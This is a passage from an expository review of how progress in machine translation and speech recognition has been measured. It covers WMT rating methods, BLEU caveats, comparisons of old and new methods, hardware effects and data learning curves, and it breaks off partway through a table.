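The raters were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They saw one translation at a time and rated it on a 100-point scale by moving a slider without numbers. For fluency, they rated how fluent the text was in the target language. For adequacy, they rated how far it expressed the same meaning as a human reference translation. They didn't see the source sentence, so they needed to know only the target language. On average, a fluency judgement took 13 seconds and an adequacy judgement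 took 18.

Anonymous workers paid for fast judgements may click at random, so the researchers built checks into every batch of 100 translations. Each batch contained 70 machine translations, 10 exact repeats, 10 human references and 10 deliberately damaged copies of machine translations. For the fluency task, a program damaged each copy by repeating two of its words elsewhere in the sentence. For the adequacy task, it deleted a run of words. The researchers then discarded the ratings of every worker who did not reliably mark the damaged copies lower than the originals. Of the raters, 321 of 557 passed for fluency and 283 of 542 for adequacy, and about 99% of those who passed gave repeated translations the same marks on average. About 140,000 of the 220,000 ratings remained, at a cost of around $30 per system.

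That left the problem of the changing test sets. To measure it, the researchers had one present-day system translate both the 2007 and the 2012 test, and workers rated the results without knowing which was which. Any difference between the two scores should reflect the difficulty of the tests, since the system was the same. The estimated gain was therefore

gain = (best 2012 system − best 2007 system) + (present-day system on 2007 test − present-day system on 2012 test)

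On average, the best system's adequacy score rose only from 54.0 in 2007 to 56.0 in 2012. The present-day system scored 65.0 on the 2007 test and 56.7 on the 2012 test, so the later test appeared 8.3 points harder. Adding the two differences gives a gain of 10.3 points. For fluency the gain was 10.4 points, of which 4.5 were the direct difference and 5.9 the correction. In other words, translation improved by about 2 points a year on a 100-point scale. The gains in points differed widely between language pairs:

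| Language pair | Direct change in adequacy | Correction for difficulty | Adequacy gain | Fluency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | +5.7 | +14.9 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| German to English | +3.3 | +11.0 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| English to Spanish | +4.7 | +7.1 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Spanish to English | −3.3 | +11.1 | 7.8 | 9.2 |
| French to English | −1.2 | +8.7 | 7.5 | 10.3 |
| English to French | +5.1 | +2.3 | 7.4 | 8.8 |
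| English to German | 0.0 | +2.9 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

Czech had the most room to improve because its best 2007 system scored far below the others that translated into English. Without Czech, the average gains fall to 8.6 points for adequacy and 8.4 for fluency. English to German hardly improved, although it had been in the campaign from the beginning.

The study's weak point is that four fifths of the average adequacy gain comes from the correction. For Spanish and French into English, the later systems scored lower on adequacy than the earlier ones, and only the correction turns the loss into a gain. The correction is sound only if the present-day system had no special advantage on the older test. But the 2007 sentences and their translations had been public for years, and a system trained on web text could have learned from them. The Czech results give some reason to suspect this, since the present-day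 system scored 52.3 BLEU on the 2007 test and 25.0 on the 2012 test. Easier sentences may explain much of that difference, but overlap with the training data would also raise the 2007 score, and would exaggerate the gain.

BLEU showed a similar pattern, with an average corrected gain of 13.5 points, but this is limited confirmation because the correction relies on the same present-day system. Read cautiously, the study suggests that adequacy improved by at least 2 points in five years if the 2012 test was no easier, and perhaps by about 10. This range is wide even though the study was careful and had 140,000 usable ratings. More ratings would not have narrowed it. A second reference system, trained only on text from before 2007, would have been more useful.

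In 2017 WMT replaced its rankings with a 100-point scale based on the study's rating method. Its organisers call this direct assessment. The scores still come from a different test set and different raters each year.

### One fixed test in the neural years

The 2014 WMT test became the closest thing that translation has to Switchboard, because developers of new neural networks kept using it after the campaign had moved on. The following BLEU scores come from *NLP-progress*, a public list of results in language processing:

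| Year | System | English to German | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Convolutional network | 25.2 | 40.5 |
| 2017 | Transformer, large version | 28.4 | 41.0 |
| 2018 | Transformer with improved training | 29.3 | 43.2 |
| 2018 | Transformer with back-translation | 35.0 | 45.6 |
| 2020 | Very deep Transformer | 30.1 | 43.8 |

Although the best score dates from 2018, progress did not necessarily stop then, because the 2018 system used back-translation, which gave it much more German or French text, and the 2020 system did not. A list of best scores therefore mixes gains from better methods with gains from more data. Among Transformers without back-translation, the German score rose by only 1.7 points in three years, while adding the extra text to the same basic network raised it by 5.7 points in one year.

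Even the 5.7 points need some caution, because half of the 2014 test consists of sentences first written in the target language and then translated into English. For these, the system has to recover the original from a translation. Back-translation trains a system on this kind of pair, which makes it score higher than it would on text originally written in English. WMT's organisers now use only texts originally written in the source language. The smaller differences in the table are also close to the size of the tokenisation effect. The German and French scores cannot be compared with each other, so a French score of 45.6 does not mean that the French translations were better than German ones that scored 35.0.

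### From neural translation to large language models

Neural networks were used in WMT for several years before neural translation systems led its official rankings. Koehn dates the campaign's first neural language models to 2011, when they helped statistical systems choose between candidate translations. The first purely neural translation system took part in 2015. Neural systems came first in most language pairs in 2016, and nearly all participants used them in 2017.

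The later move to large language models also built on earlier translation research. Translation researchers had long used plain text in the target language to make output more natural. In 2014 one group trained an n-gram language model for WMT on 976 billion tokens (words or punctuation marks) of English web text, which Koehn contrasts with 8 billion for GPT-2, OpenAI's neural language model of 2019. This compares only the amount of text, and a neural network can learn far more from each sentence than a table of word counts can. Koehn points out that developers of language models took the Transformer, back-translation and a method of splitting rare words into pieces from translation research. He rejects the idea that language models learned to translate unaided, as an unexpected by-product of predicting text.

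Large language models entered WMT as an alternative to dedicated translation systems in 2023. The organisers added OpenAI's GPT-4 themselves, and it shared first place in some language pairs. They titled that year's findings *LLMs are here but not quite there yet*. In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, had the first clear win, leading in most of the language pairs. That year's findings were titled *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*. In November 2025 Koehn described large language models as making up "essentially all submissions today".

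*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that all but one of the outside submissions used a generative language model, although several combined it with an older encoder-decoder network. Twenty-three submissions started from an existing model, most often Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma, and trained it further. Only eight relied on instructions to the model without training it further. Many still used back-translation or other artificial data, and some generated several translations and selected the best, as statistical systems had done.

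General-purpose models nevertheless had the best results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which no team had adapted for the competition, beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. It used much more computing power to translate than its competitors did, because it wrote out intermediate reasoning first. Translating the main test set took 16.4 million output tokens and cost about $251, compared with 3.5 million tokens and $32 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

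### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their 2025 findings *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. They used a neural network to predict from the source text alone how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. For English news they collected only opinion pieces, whose style tends to be more complex. They asked raters to judge only the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. These choices make it easier to tell good systems apart, but they mean that a lower score than in 2024 would not be a sign of decline. DARPA's managers had made similar choices in speech recognition.

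For most language pairs, raters marked each error as minor or major and then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100. The best system averaged 94.5 for English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, and 82.1 for English into Italian. This difference probably doesn't mean that machines translate better into Bhojpuri, which has far less training text. Different people rated the two languages, and raters who know of better translations may be stricter. The paper warns against comparing absolute scores across languages for this reason. Raters of the same language did not always agree either. The correlation between their scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.23 for Chinese, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

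Automatic scores also had problems. The organisers received too many submissions for people to rate them all, so they combined five automatic measures to choose which ones to send to the raters. A relatively small model called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on these measures in all but one language pair, but human raters placed it well below the best systems. Some teams had used one of the five measures as a training signal, repeating a problem seen earlier when statistical systems were tuned to raise their BLEU scores.

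With these reservations, the 2025 results show that for most passages at least one system produced a translation that raters scored above 90, but even the best system in each language pair often fell short of that. Transcribed speech was the hardest material, probably because the transcripts contained speech recognition errors. Fiction surprisingly scored highest, but the organisers had too few stories to select difficult ones, and raters who look for errors may miss a flat style. Translation from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, failed almost completely, with the best system averaging 11.5. Separate tests also found weaknesses in handling unusual spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender. The organisers of a related task at WMT (2025) describe general translation between widely used languages as nearly human in quality, but specialised terminology as far from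 solved.

The 2026 campaign moves further towards languages with little data. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced up to 20 language pairs, including English into Belarusian, Kazakh, Northern Sámi and Ligurian, a regional language of Italy. Systems also receive instructions on how to translate a text. The human results are due at the conference in Budapest, scheduled for 28 and 29 October (WMT, 2026). An early automatic analysis, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), ranks machine translations corrected by people above all other entries and translations that people wrote from scratch in the middle. Its developers say they can't tell without human ratings whether this reflects real quality or a bias in their measure towards polished text.

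Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists papers on several systems in which language models plan, check and revise a translation in separate steps. It also lists a paper on a system for Northern Sámi and English that uses dictionaries and hand-written rules, the same general method Systran used when it entered the first WMT twenty years earlier. Northern Sámi has perhaps 25,000 speakers and little translated text, so rules can still be practical for it.

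## Old and new methods compared on the same test

Running an old and a new system on the same test rules out a change in the test's difficulty as the reason their scores differ, which a yearly series of results does not. The systems can still differ in their training data and in how much effort developers put into them. Researchers made such comparisons at each major change of method, and the new method's early performance ranged from being worse than the old method in some respects to making about a third fewer errors.

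### Candide against Systran, 1992 to 1994

DARPA had IBM's statistical system Candide and the rule-based system Systran translate the same French newspaper articles, many of them about company mergers. Systran's developers had worked on it for more than twenty years, and some people considered it the best system in the world. Candide was an experimental program about four years old.

White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994) explain in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* that raters scored adequacy for fragments, usually shorter than a sentence, and fluency for whole sentences, both on a five-point scale. The organisers then converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. They introduced these measures only after the 1992 test, so the 1992 scores probably come from a later rating of saved output.

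| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systran (rule-based) | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |
| Candide (statistical) | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |

*The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that in 1993 Candide scored 7% higher than Systran on fluency and 10% lower on adequacy. Both systems were far below people translating without machine help, who scored 0.833 on fluency and 0.840 on adequacy.

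The split fits the noisy-channel formula. Candide's language model learned which word sequences are likely from English text alone, which directly helps fluency. Its translation model, which has to preserve the meaning, learned from 2.2 million sentence pairs, mostly from the proceedings of the Canadian Parliament, and presumably few of those pairs were about mergers.

Candide's adequacy rose by 0.095 between the two tests and Systran's by 0.057, so the newer system was catching up. It is unclear how much of Candide's gain came from better statistics. In *Candide*, DellaPietra and DellaPietra (1994) list the changes to the system as larger vocabularies, more training text, translation probabilities that depend on context, a language model that links distant words, and better tables of word endings. The team made all these changes within a year and did not publish a separate score for each.

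Candide also used rules alongside its statistics, applying them before translation to make French and English look more alike. For example, it rearranged "my aunt's pen" to resemble "le stylo de ma tante". Mitchell recounts that Yorick Wilks, speaking for the rule-based side at the 1992 Montreal conference, had predicted something like this. Wilks compared IBM's method to the soup that a traveller claims to make from a stone while borrowing the real ingredients.

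In January 1994 DARPA invited more commercial systems and used general news for half of the articles. Candide scored 0.524 for fluency and 0.638 for adequacy. The best French system, a commercial product called XLT, scored 0.554 and 0.786. White and colleagues report that Systran had improved on every measure since 1993. If the two years' scores are comparable, Systran's fluency was above 0.540, so it had overtaken Candide on that measure. But readers answered 78% of comprehension questions correctly from Candide's output and only 68% from Systran's. Six years after IBM first presented the method, statistical translation could compete with commercial systems but had not beaten them.

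### The NIST evaluation of 2005

By 2005 the positions had reversed. NIST (2005) tested translation into English on 100 news articles in Arabic and 100 in Chinese. In the main track, developers could train on anything the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes language data, had released before December 2004. Systran entered again, this time against statistical systems from Google, the Information Sciences Institute in California and others.

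| System | BLEU, Arabic | BLEU, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Google (statistical) | 0.513 | 0.353 |
| Information Sciences Institute (statistical) | 0.466 | 0.307 |
| Systran (rule-based) | 0.108 | 0.147 |

Google's score was 4.8 times Systran's in Arabic and 2.4 times in Chinese. It beat the runner-up by only 10% in Arabic and 15% in Chinese, so the leading statistical systems shared most of its advantage over Systran. Google's scores were practically the same in a second track that allowed any public data. In *The machines do the translating* (2005), Och, the researcher behind the entry, credited the company's computing infrastructure, which made it easy to run many experiments on huge data sets.

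The BLEU ratios almost certainly exaggerate the difference in quality, because developers tuned statistical systems to BLEU. NIST's own results are another reason to doubt the ratios. The company Linear B had people who spoke no Arabic improve the English that its statistical system produced, yet the improved text scored 0.430, lower than the output of five fully automatic systems.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. They gave two counterexamples. Human judges preferred Linear B's entry to entries with higher BLEU scores, and BLEU greatly underrated Systran in a comparison with statistical systems.

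Google's later switch from rule-based to statistical translation is better evidence that the statistical method had become more useful. Kenny (2018), in *Sustaining Disruption?*, dates the switch to about 2007. Quality may not have been the only reason for it, because a system that learns from examples is also easier to extend to new languages.

### Deep networks in speech recognition

The comparison was cleaner in speech recognition. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) replaced the Gaussian mixtures in a Microsoft recogniser with a neural network and kept the hidden Markov model. They trained both versions on the same 309 hours of Switchboard recordings. The word error rate fell by about 32% on both test sets, from 23.6% to 16.1% on the Switchboard part of the 2000 test and from 27.4% to 18.5% on telephone calls from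 a 2003 test.

The network's 16.1% error rate was not a clear record, since it was about level with the 16.4% that Cambridge reached in 2002. But Cambridge had combined six versions of its recogniser, and a single, much simpler system could now do as well. Neither the network nor the older version adapted to individual speakers, as the best systems did, which is why the older version's 23.6% was worse than Cambridge's 19.3% in 2000.

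The researchers also varied the size and shape of the network. These are error rates on the 2000 test, before some final training steps that brought the seven-layer network down to 16.1%:

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2,000 | 24.2% |
| 2 | about 2,000 | 20.4% |
| 3 | about 2,000 | 18.4% |
| 5 | about 2,000 | 17.2% |
| 7 | about 2,000 | 17.1% |
| 1 | about 4,600 | 22.6% |
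| 1 | about 16,000 | 22.1% |

With one layer of 2,000 units, the network did worse than the Gaussian mixtures. Widening that layer to 4,600 units gave it about as many adjustable weights as the seven-layer network, but its error rate was still 22.6%, so adding weights without adding layers helped little. Most of the improvement came from adding the second and third layers, and layers beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

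The network's outputs had also changed. Most hybrid recognisers of the 1990s had a few outputs for each speech sound, regardless of the sounds next to it. Seide and colleagues used more than 9,000, each for part of a sound in a particular kind of context, because the vowel in "cat" differs slightly from the one in "man". Earlier Microsoft experiments on spoken search queries had found that such outputs reduced errors even in networks of the same depth. Gaussian-mixture systems had divided sounds in this way for years, and training the new network depended on their list of units and their estimates of where each unit began and ended in the recordings.

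Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, collected results from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. In each row of this table, both methods used the same training data:

| Test | Training speech | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 test | 309 hours | 23.6% | 16.1% | 32% |
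| Telephone calls, 2003 test | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Bing voice search (queries with any error) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
| YouTube | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The famous one-third cut in errors on Switchboard is the largest in a wide range of results. The quality of the older system explains part of the spread. IBM's broadcast news recogniser already adapted to each speaker and used several other refinements, so the network had less room to improve on it. A forecaster who knew only the Switchboard result would have greatly overestimated the gains on the other tasks.

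The review also compares the new method with the old one trained on more data. Gaussian mixtures trained on about 2,000 hours of speech and adapted to speakers had an error rate of 18.6% on the 2003 calls, practically the same as the 18.5% of the network trained on 309 hours. On the 2000 test, their error rate was 17.1%, slightly worse than the network's. On these two tests, changing the method reduced errors at least as much as speaker adaptation and six or seven times the data combined. At Google, a network trained on 5,870 hours of voice input had an error rate of 12.3%, against 16.0% for Gaussian mixtures trained on much more data.

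### Neural translation in 2015 and 2016

Neural translation did worse than phrase-based translation at first. *Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2018) charts both methods' scores on the same test, WMT's 2013 English-to-German set. In 2015 the neural system scored 18.9 BLEU and the phrase-based system 20.8. In 2016 the neural system scored 24.7 and the phrase-based system 21.5. Phrase-based systems had gained only 1.2 points in the three years before that.

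The University of Montreal's neural system nevertheless did well in the 2015 campaign. Communications of the ACM's *Deep Learning Takes on Translation* quotes Kyunghyun Cho, who worked on the system, as saying that for the first time Google's translations were no better than the academic systems'.

The 2016 campaign allows a closer comparison, because the University of Edinburgh entered neural and statistical systems that all kept to the organisers' training data. These are some of the results for English to German:

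| System | Method | BLEU | Rank from human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Neural | 34.2 | 1 |
| Edinburgh | Statistical, using syntax | 30.6 | 3 |
| PROMT | Rule-based | 23.4 | 5–10 |
| Edinburgh | Statistical, phrase-based | 28.4 | 13–14 |

The neural system scored 12% higher than Edinburgh's better statistical system and 20% higher than its phrase-based one. From German to English, the neural system's lead over the phrase-based system was 10%. The judges ranked PROMT's rule-based system above Edinburgh's phrase-based one, even though its BLEU score was much lower. This makes it more likely that BLEU also exaggerated Systran's defeat in 2005.

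Edinburgh's experiments show how close neural and statistical systems had been shortly before. Early neural systems had a fixed vocabulary. When translating "indoor temperature" into German, one produced a marker for an unknown word and another produced "Innenpool", or indoor pool. Edinburgh's researchers split rare words into pieces so that their network could assemble "Innentemperatur". This raised the English-to-German score from 22.0 to 22.8, still below a statistical system's 24.4. Four such networks together reached 23.6. The score rose to 26.5 only after the team added back-translated German text.

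The statistical system had always used plain German text, through its language model. The neural system lost at first, but won once its developers found a way to use such text too. The same comparison could therefore have favoured either method in 2015, depending on whether they had done so yet.

The human ratings of 2016 were less one-sided than the BLEU scores. Averaged over four languages translated into English, Edinburgh's neural system was 13% ahead of an anonymous online service on fluency but only 1% ahead on adequacy. It scored lower than the service on adequacy when translating from Romanian and Russian. Candide had also led on fluency while trailing on adequacy. Both times the method changed, the new systems wrote better English before they became reliably better at conveying the meaning.

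Bentivogli, Bisazza and colleagues (2016), in *Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation Quality*, examined the errors in lectures translated from English to German for a 2015 competition, which, as Kenny notes, the neural system had won by 5.3 BLEU points. Professional translators corrected each system's output, and a program sorted the corrections by type. The neural output needed about a quarter less editing than the best statistical output. Popescu-Belis (2019), in *Context in Neural Machine Translation*, summarises the study as finding about 20% fewer wrong words and wrong word forms, and up to 50% fewer mistakes in word order, especially in the position of German verbs. The advantage was smaller on long sentences. The neural system sometimes left out words, including negations, which a reader who sees only the fluent translation can easily miss.

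Popescu-Belis reviews later studies with similar findings. In one, translators corrected 100 sentences from online courses in each of four languages. The neural output was better overall, but not on omissions and mistranslations. The same researchers then added product advertisements and patents and found no clear saving in editing effort. In another study, neural systems lost quality quickly on subjects outside their training data. The size of the advantage therefore depended on the material, as it had in speech recognition.

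Google's comparison had the largest practical effect, because it led the company to replace its phrase-based service. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) had people rate translations by the old system, the neural system and humans on a scale from 0 to 6. For English to Spanish, the average rose from 4.89 with the phrase-based system to 5.43 with the neural one, and human translations averaged 5.50. For Chinese to English, it rose from 3.69 to 4.26, and human translations averaged 4.64.

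Google's well-known claim of 60% fewer errors is based on how much of the gap between the old system's score and the human score the new system closed, not on a count of mistakes. The new system closed 87% and 60% of that gap, and 49% and 25% of the gap to the top of the scale. Google trained both systems on its own data, so outsiders could not check whether the data was equally good for each.

Salim Roukos, one of the inventors of BLEU, told Communications of the ACM that neural networks had brought "step-function" improvements to speech and image recognition, but that the gain in translation "has not been as great" so far. The same-test results are consistent with his view, but the gains can't be compared exactly because BLEU scores can't be converted into error rates.

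### How long the winners had existed

The winning methods were based on old ideas. IBM presented statistical translation in 1988, 17 years before Google's victory in the NIST evaluation. Hybrid neural recognisers existed by about 1990 but took about twenty years to overtake the standard systems. Sennrich traces the encoder-decoder network to 1987 work by Allen, whose system had a vocabulary of 30 to 40 words, while Saphra and colleagues trace it to a 1997 design by Ñeco and Forcada. The idea was therefore about two or three decades old, depending on the date used, when it won at WMT.

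The early neural methods had trailed the standard ones in different ways. The hybrid recognisers scored nearly as well as the standard systems. The early encoder-decoders were demonstrations on tiny problems, and a public test would have revealed little about them. Schwenk and colleagues' neural language model of 2006 worked inside a statistical translation system, so it improved the older method instead of competing with it. Devlin and colleagues extended this approach in 2014 and won a best-paper award, which Saphra and colleagues regard as a sign that the field's attitude to neural networks had changed. Someone following the research could have seen neural components become more useful before neural systems took over.

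These histories include only the ideas that eventually won, so a forecaster cannot use them alone to estimate the chance that a currently losing method will win. Saphra and colleagues recall that many researchers tried to add syntax and meaning to statistical translation, often with good results on small data sets. Google tested the promising methods at full scale, but its statistical system remained a table of phrases to the end. Estimating a losing method's chances would also require a count of all the ideas that lost for twenty years and kept losing after that.

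Losing methods also need funding. DARPA kept funding Candide partly because George Doddington, who headed the programme, wanted to advance future technology rather than find the best system for current users. In the early tests, the research teams also submitted translations made with human help, but the organisers dropped these in August 1994 to measure the underlying algorithms alone.

### The hardware lottery

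Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Saphra and colleagues apply this argument to translation. For decades, manufacturers could make transistors smaller without raising the power a chip consumed, and individual processors became steadily faster. When they could no longer do this, they turned to chips that do many calculations in parallel, as graphics processors already did. Graphics processors work best when every part of the chip does the same operation, which is mostly the case when training a neural network but not when searching a large phrase table.

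The long delays fit this account. Bentivogli and colleagues, quoted by Kenny, judged that neural translation had until then been "too computationally costly and resource demanding" to compete. Even in 2016, according to Popescu-Belis, Google's largest system needed 96 graphics processors for six days. Convolutional networks and then the Transformer suited the hardware still better, because they dropped the step-by-step processing that had slowed the training of earlier networks.

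Hardware explains less about why neural systems won in 2016 rather than 2015. Edinburgh's network went from losing to winning when the team found a way to use German text that had no English translation. Earlier encoder-decoders had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers and did badly on long sentences, a problem that attention solved. Both improvements were useful only because researchers could already train large networks, but neither came from faster chips.

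The Switchboard experiments separate the effects of hardware and method a little further. They suggest that the shallow networks of the 1990s needed more than extra computing power. A network with a single layer of 16,000 units, far larger than was practical then, had an error rate of 22.1%, a relative improvement of only 6% over the Gaussian mixtures. The 32% gain required several layers. Training them took more computing power than was available in the 1990s, so both better hardware and the decision to use it for deeper networks were necessary.

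The earlier change from rules to statistics fits the argument less well. IBM trained Candide's translation model in about 3,600 processor-hours on fifteen ordinary workstations, or roughly ten days. Berger and colleagues found that only 5% of Candide's errors came from failing to find the translation that the model rated highest. The rest came from the model itself, so a faster search would have corrected few errors. More computing power could still have helped indirectly. The team limited its context-sensitive translation probabilities to the 2,000 most common English words because the probabilities took so long to compute.

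Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave *Communications of the ACM* four reasons for the success of neural networks: faster hardware, more data, better details in the algorithms, and the fact that "People started believing." He said neural networks had a reputation for being hard to train, which faded as researchers shared code and methods. If that reputation led many people to avoid a workable method, it caused part of the delay.

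The strong form of Hooker's claim, that a different kind of chip would have produced a different winner, is also hard to test. Neural networks beat phrase tables in the same-test comparisons, but on hardware that suited neural networks, and the comparisons cannot show how a rival would have done after twenty years of chips and software designed for it. The evidence is more useful for explaining when neural methods became practical.

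## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Most comparisons of an old and a new method on the same test use one training set, so they show which method is better with that amount of data, but not what would happen with ten times more or less. To measure the effect of data size, researchers train the same kind of system on larger and larger parts of a collection and score each version on one test. The relation between the amount of data and the score is the system's learning curve.

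### Two simple shapes

Many learning curves roughly follow a power law,

error = a · D^(−b)

where D is the amount of training data, a sets the general level of error and b sets how fast the error falls as the data grow. If b is 0.2, doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−0.2), which is 0.87, so it removes about 13% of the errors. The next doubling removes 13% of what is left. Halving the error takes five doublings, or 32 times the data, and halving it again takes another 32 times. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −b.

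No real system reaches zero error, if only because some reference transcripts are wrong. Researchers therefore often add a constant, c, for the error that no amount of data removes, which gives error = c + a · D^(−b).

In a second simple pattern, every doubling of the data changes the score by the same number of points. This is a straight line on a chart where only the data axis is logarithmic, and researchers have often described the growth of BLEU this way. Over a limited range the two patterns are hard to tell apart. Suppose that both start at an error rate of 40% and reach 20% after five doublings:

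| Doublings of the data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, b = 0.2 | 40% | 34.8% | 30.3% | 26.4% | 23.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed gain of 4 points | 40% | 36% | 32% | 28% | 24% | 20% | 0% |

The two predicted error rates differ by at most 2 percentage points over the first five doublings of the training data, a gap small enough for ordinary variation between training runs to hide. After ten doublings, one is 10% and the other is zero.

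### From ten minutes of speech to thousands of hours

Lamel, Gauvain and Adda (2002) wanted to reduce the cost of building a recogniser for broadcast news. In *Unsupervised acoustic model training*, they used an existing recogniser to transcribe raw recordings and trained new systems on its output. For comparison, they also trained systems on human transcripts. Moore (2003) reprinted their error rates in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. The first two columns below show the results with human transcripts, and the last two are calculated from them.

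| Hours of speech | Word error rate | Points gained per doubling | Share of errors removed per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | | |
| 1 | 33.3% | about 8 | about 17% |
| 33 | 20.7% | 2.5 | 9% |
| 67 | 19.1% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 123 | 18.0% | 1.3 | 7% |

The gain per doubling shrinks in both columns, so neither a straight line nor a pure power law fits the whole range. Either fits well enough from 33 hours upwards, but that part of the range has only three points.

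The other results show that the benefit of an hour of speech depends on how it was transcribed. With machine-made transcripts, 135 hours gave an error rate of 23.4%, worse than 33 hours with human transcripts. When the researchers cut the text for the language model from more than 1,000 million words to 1.8 million, the error rate with the same 135 hours rose from 23.4% to 37.4%, an increase of about 1.5 points for each halving of the text. Cutting the recordings from 135 hours to 27 raised the error rate by about 1.9 points per halving. Doubling the text therefore helped roughly as much as doubling the recordings, but text was much easier to collect in bulk.

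A larger training set may also need a larger model. Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, tested this with an older hybrid recogniser, whose network had one hidden layer and 54 outputs, one for each type of speech sound. Researchers had worried that such simple networks could not make use of large amounts of speech. According to *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000), Ellis and Morgan trained a network for every combination of four hidden-layer sizes, from 500 to 4,000 units, and four training sets, from 9 to 74 hours. Error rates kept falling over the whole range as long as the network grew with the data.

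The team then doubled both once more. Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, gives the results for a related set of networks, which used a different description of the sound:

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% |

The first step removed 9% of the errors and the second 10%. The second figure may partly reflect better labels of which sound occurred when, because the largest network was also trained on those. Ellis and Morgan reported diminishing returns for their largest systems. Their test was also only about half an hour long, so a difference of one percentage point may not mean much.

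Doubling both the network and the data roughly quadruples the computation needed for training, and the last network took three weeks to train on special-purpose hardware. Ellis and Morgan found that, for a fixed training time, about 25 slices of sound for each adjustable weight worked best. A laboratory that could not train the larger network would therefore have gained less from the extra recordings, and a learning curve measured with one small network would have underestimated the benefit of more data.

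Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu avoided that problem in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) by searching for the best network size at each amount of data. They used roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time on four tasks, including speech recognition and translation. For speech, they trained on up to 11,940 hours of audio and counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. The error followed a power law with b = 0.299. When they held the network's size fixed, a network with 1.7 million weights stopped improving at around 170 hours, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours.

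Hestness and colleagues also compared two designs of speech network, one with attention and one without. One had a lower error rate, but b, the steepness of the learning curve, was practically the same for both. They found the same for several language models and concluded that a better design moves the learning curve down without making it steeper. Moore had noticed something similar in an earlier experiment by Lamel's group. Using closed captions to filter out doubtful machine transcripts lowered the error rate, but the gain from each doubling of the training data stayed about the same.

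Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, found much slower gains on a different measure. Drawing on 23,000 hours of untranscribed voice commands recorded in people's homes, they trained networks at Amazon to predict the next few slices of sound. They fitted a power law plus a constant, with b = 0.019, which means that removing 5% of the avoidable prediction error takes 14 times as much data. Because the networks predicted sound rather than words, this result doesn't show that speech recognition had almost stopped benefiting from data. Droppo and Elibol left the link between the two to later work.

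Their comparison of two designs also counts somewhat against the conclusion of Hestness and colleagues. They plotted the same prediction error against training compute for the Transformer and for the LSTM, an older type of network that processes its input step by step. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the Transformer improved faster. Doubling the compute removed 12.7% of the avoidable error for the Transformer and 10.9% for the LSTM. This small difference adds up over many doublings, so the Transformer should eventually have the lower error.

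Later work has extended such curves to the much larger systems now in use. *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR* (2025) cites a project on large multilingual models that both transcribe and translate. In that project, model size, data and compute predicted scores on the two tasks directly and reasonably well. Such predictions are more useful to a forecaster than a curve for prediction error alone.

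### Moore's forecast of the hours needed

Moore wanted to know how much speech a recogniser would need to match a human listener. He first estimated that people have heard about 1,000 hours of speech by age two, 10,000 by age ten and 150,000 by age eighty. These are rough guesses. For adults, for example, he assumed two hours of conversation and 3.7 hours of radio or television a day.

Moore then extrapolated the results of Lamel's group as straight lines against the logarithm of the hours of training data. With 10,000 hours, enough for a child to understand speech well, a recogniser would still have an error rate of 10% to 20%. Reaching an error rate near zero would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours according to the 2002 results, and 3 to 10 million hours according to the group's earlier results. These totals equal 4 to 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore concluded that collecting more data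 would not be enough and that the field needed a method that changed the slope of the line.

The forecast was much less certain than these ranges suggest, because the results covered only three doublings beyond 15 hours or so, and he extended them by twelve or more. This table uses the error rates for human transcripts to show how much depends on the choice of curve:

| Curve | Hours for an error rate of 5% | Hours for zero error |
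|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the results at 33 and 123 hours | 69,000 | 790,000 |
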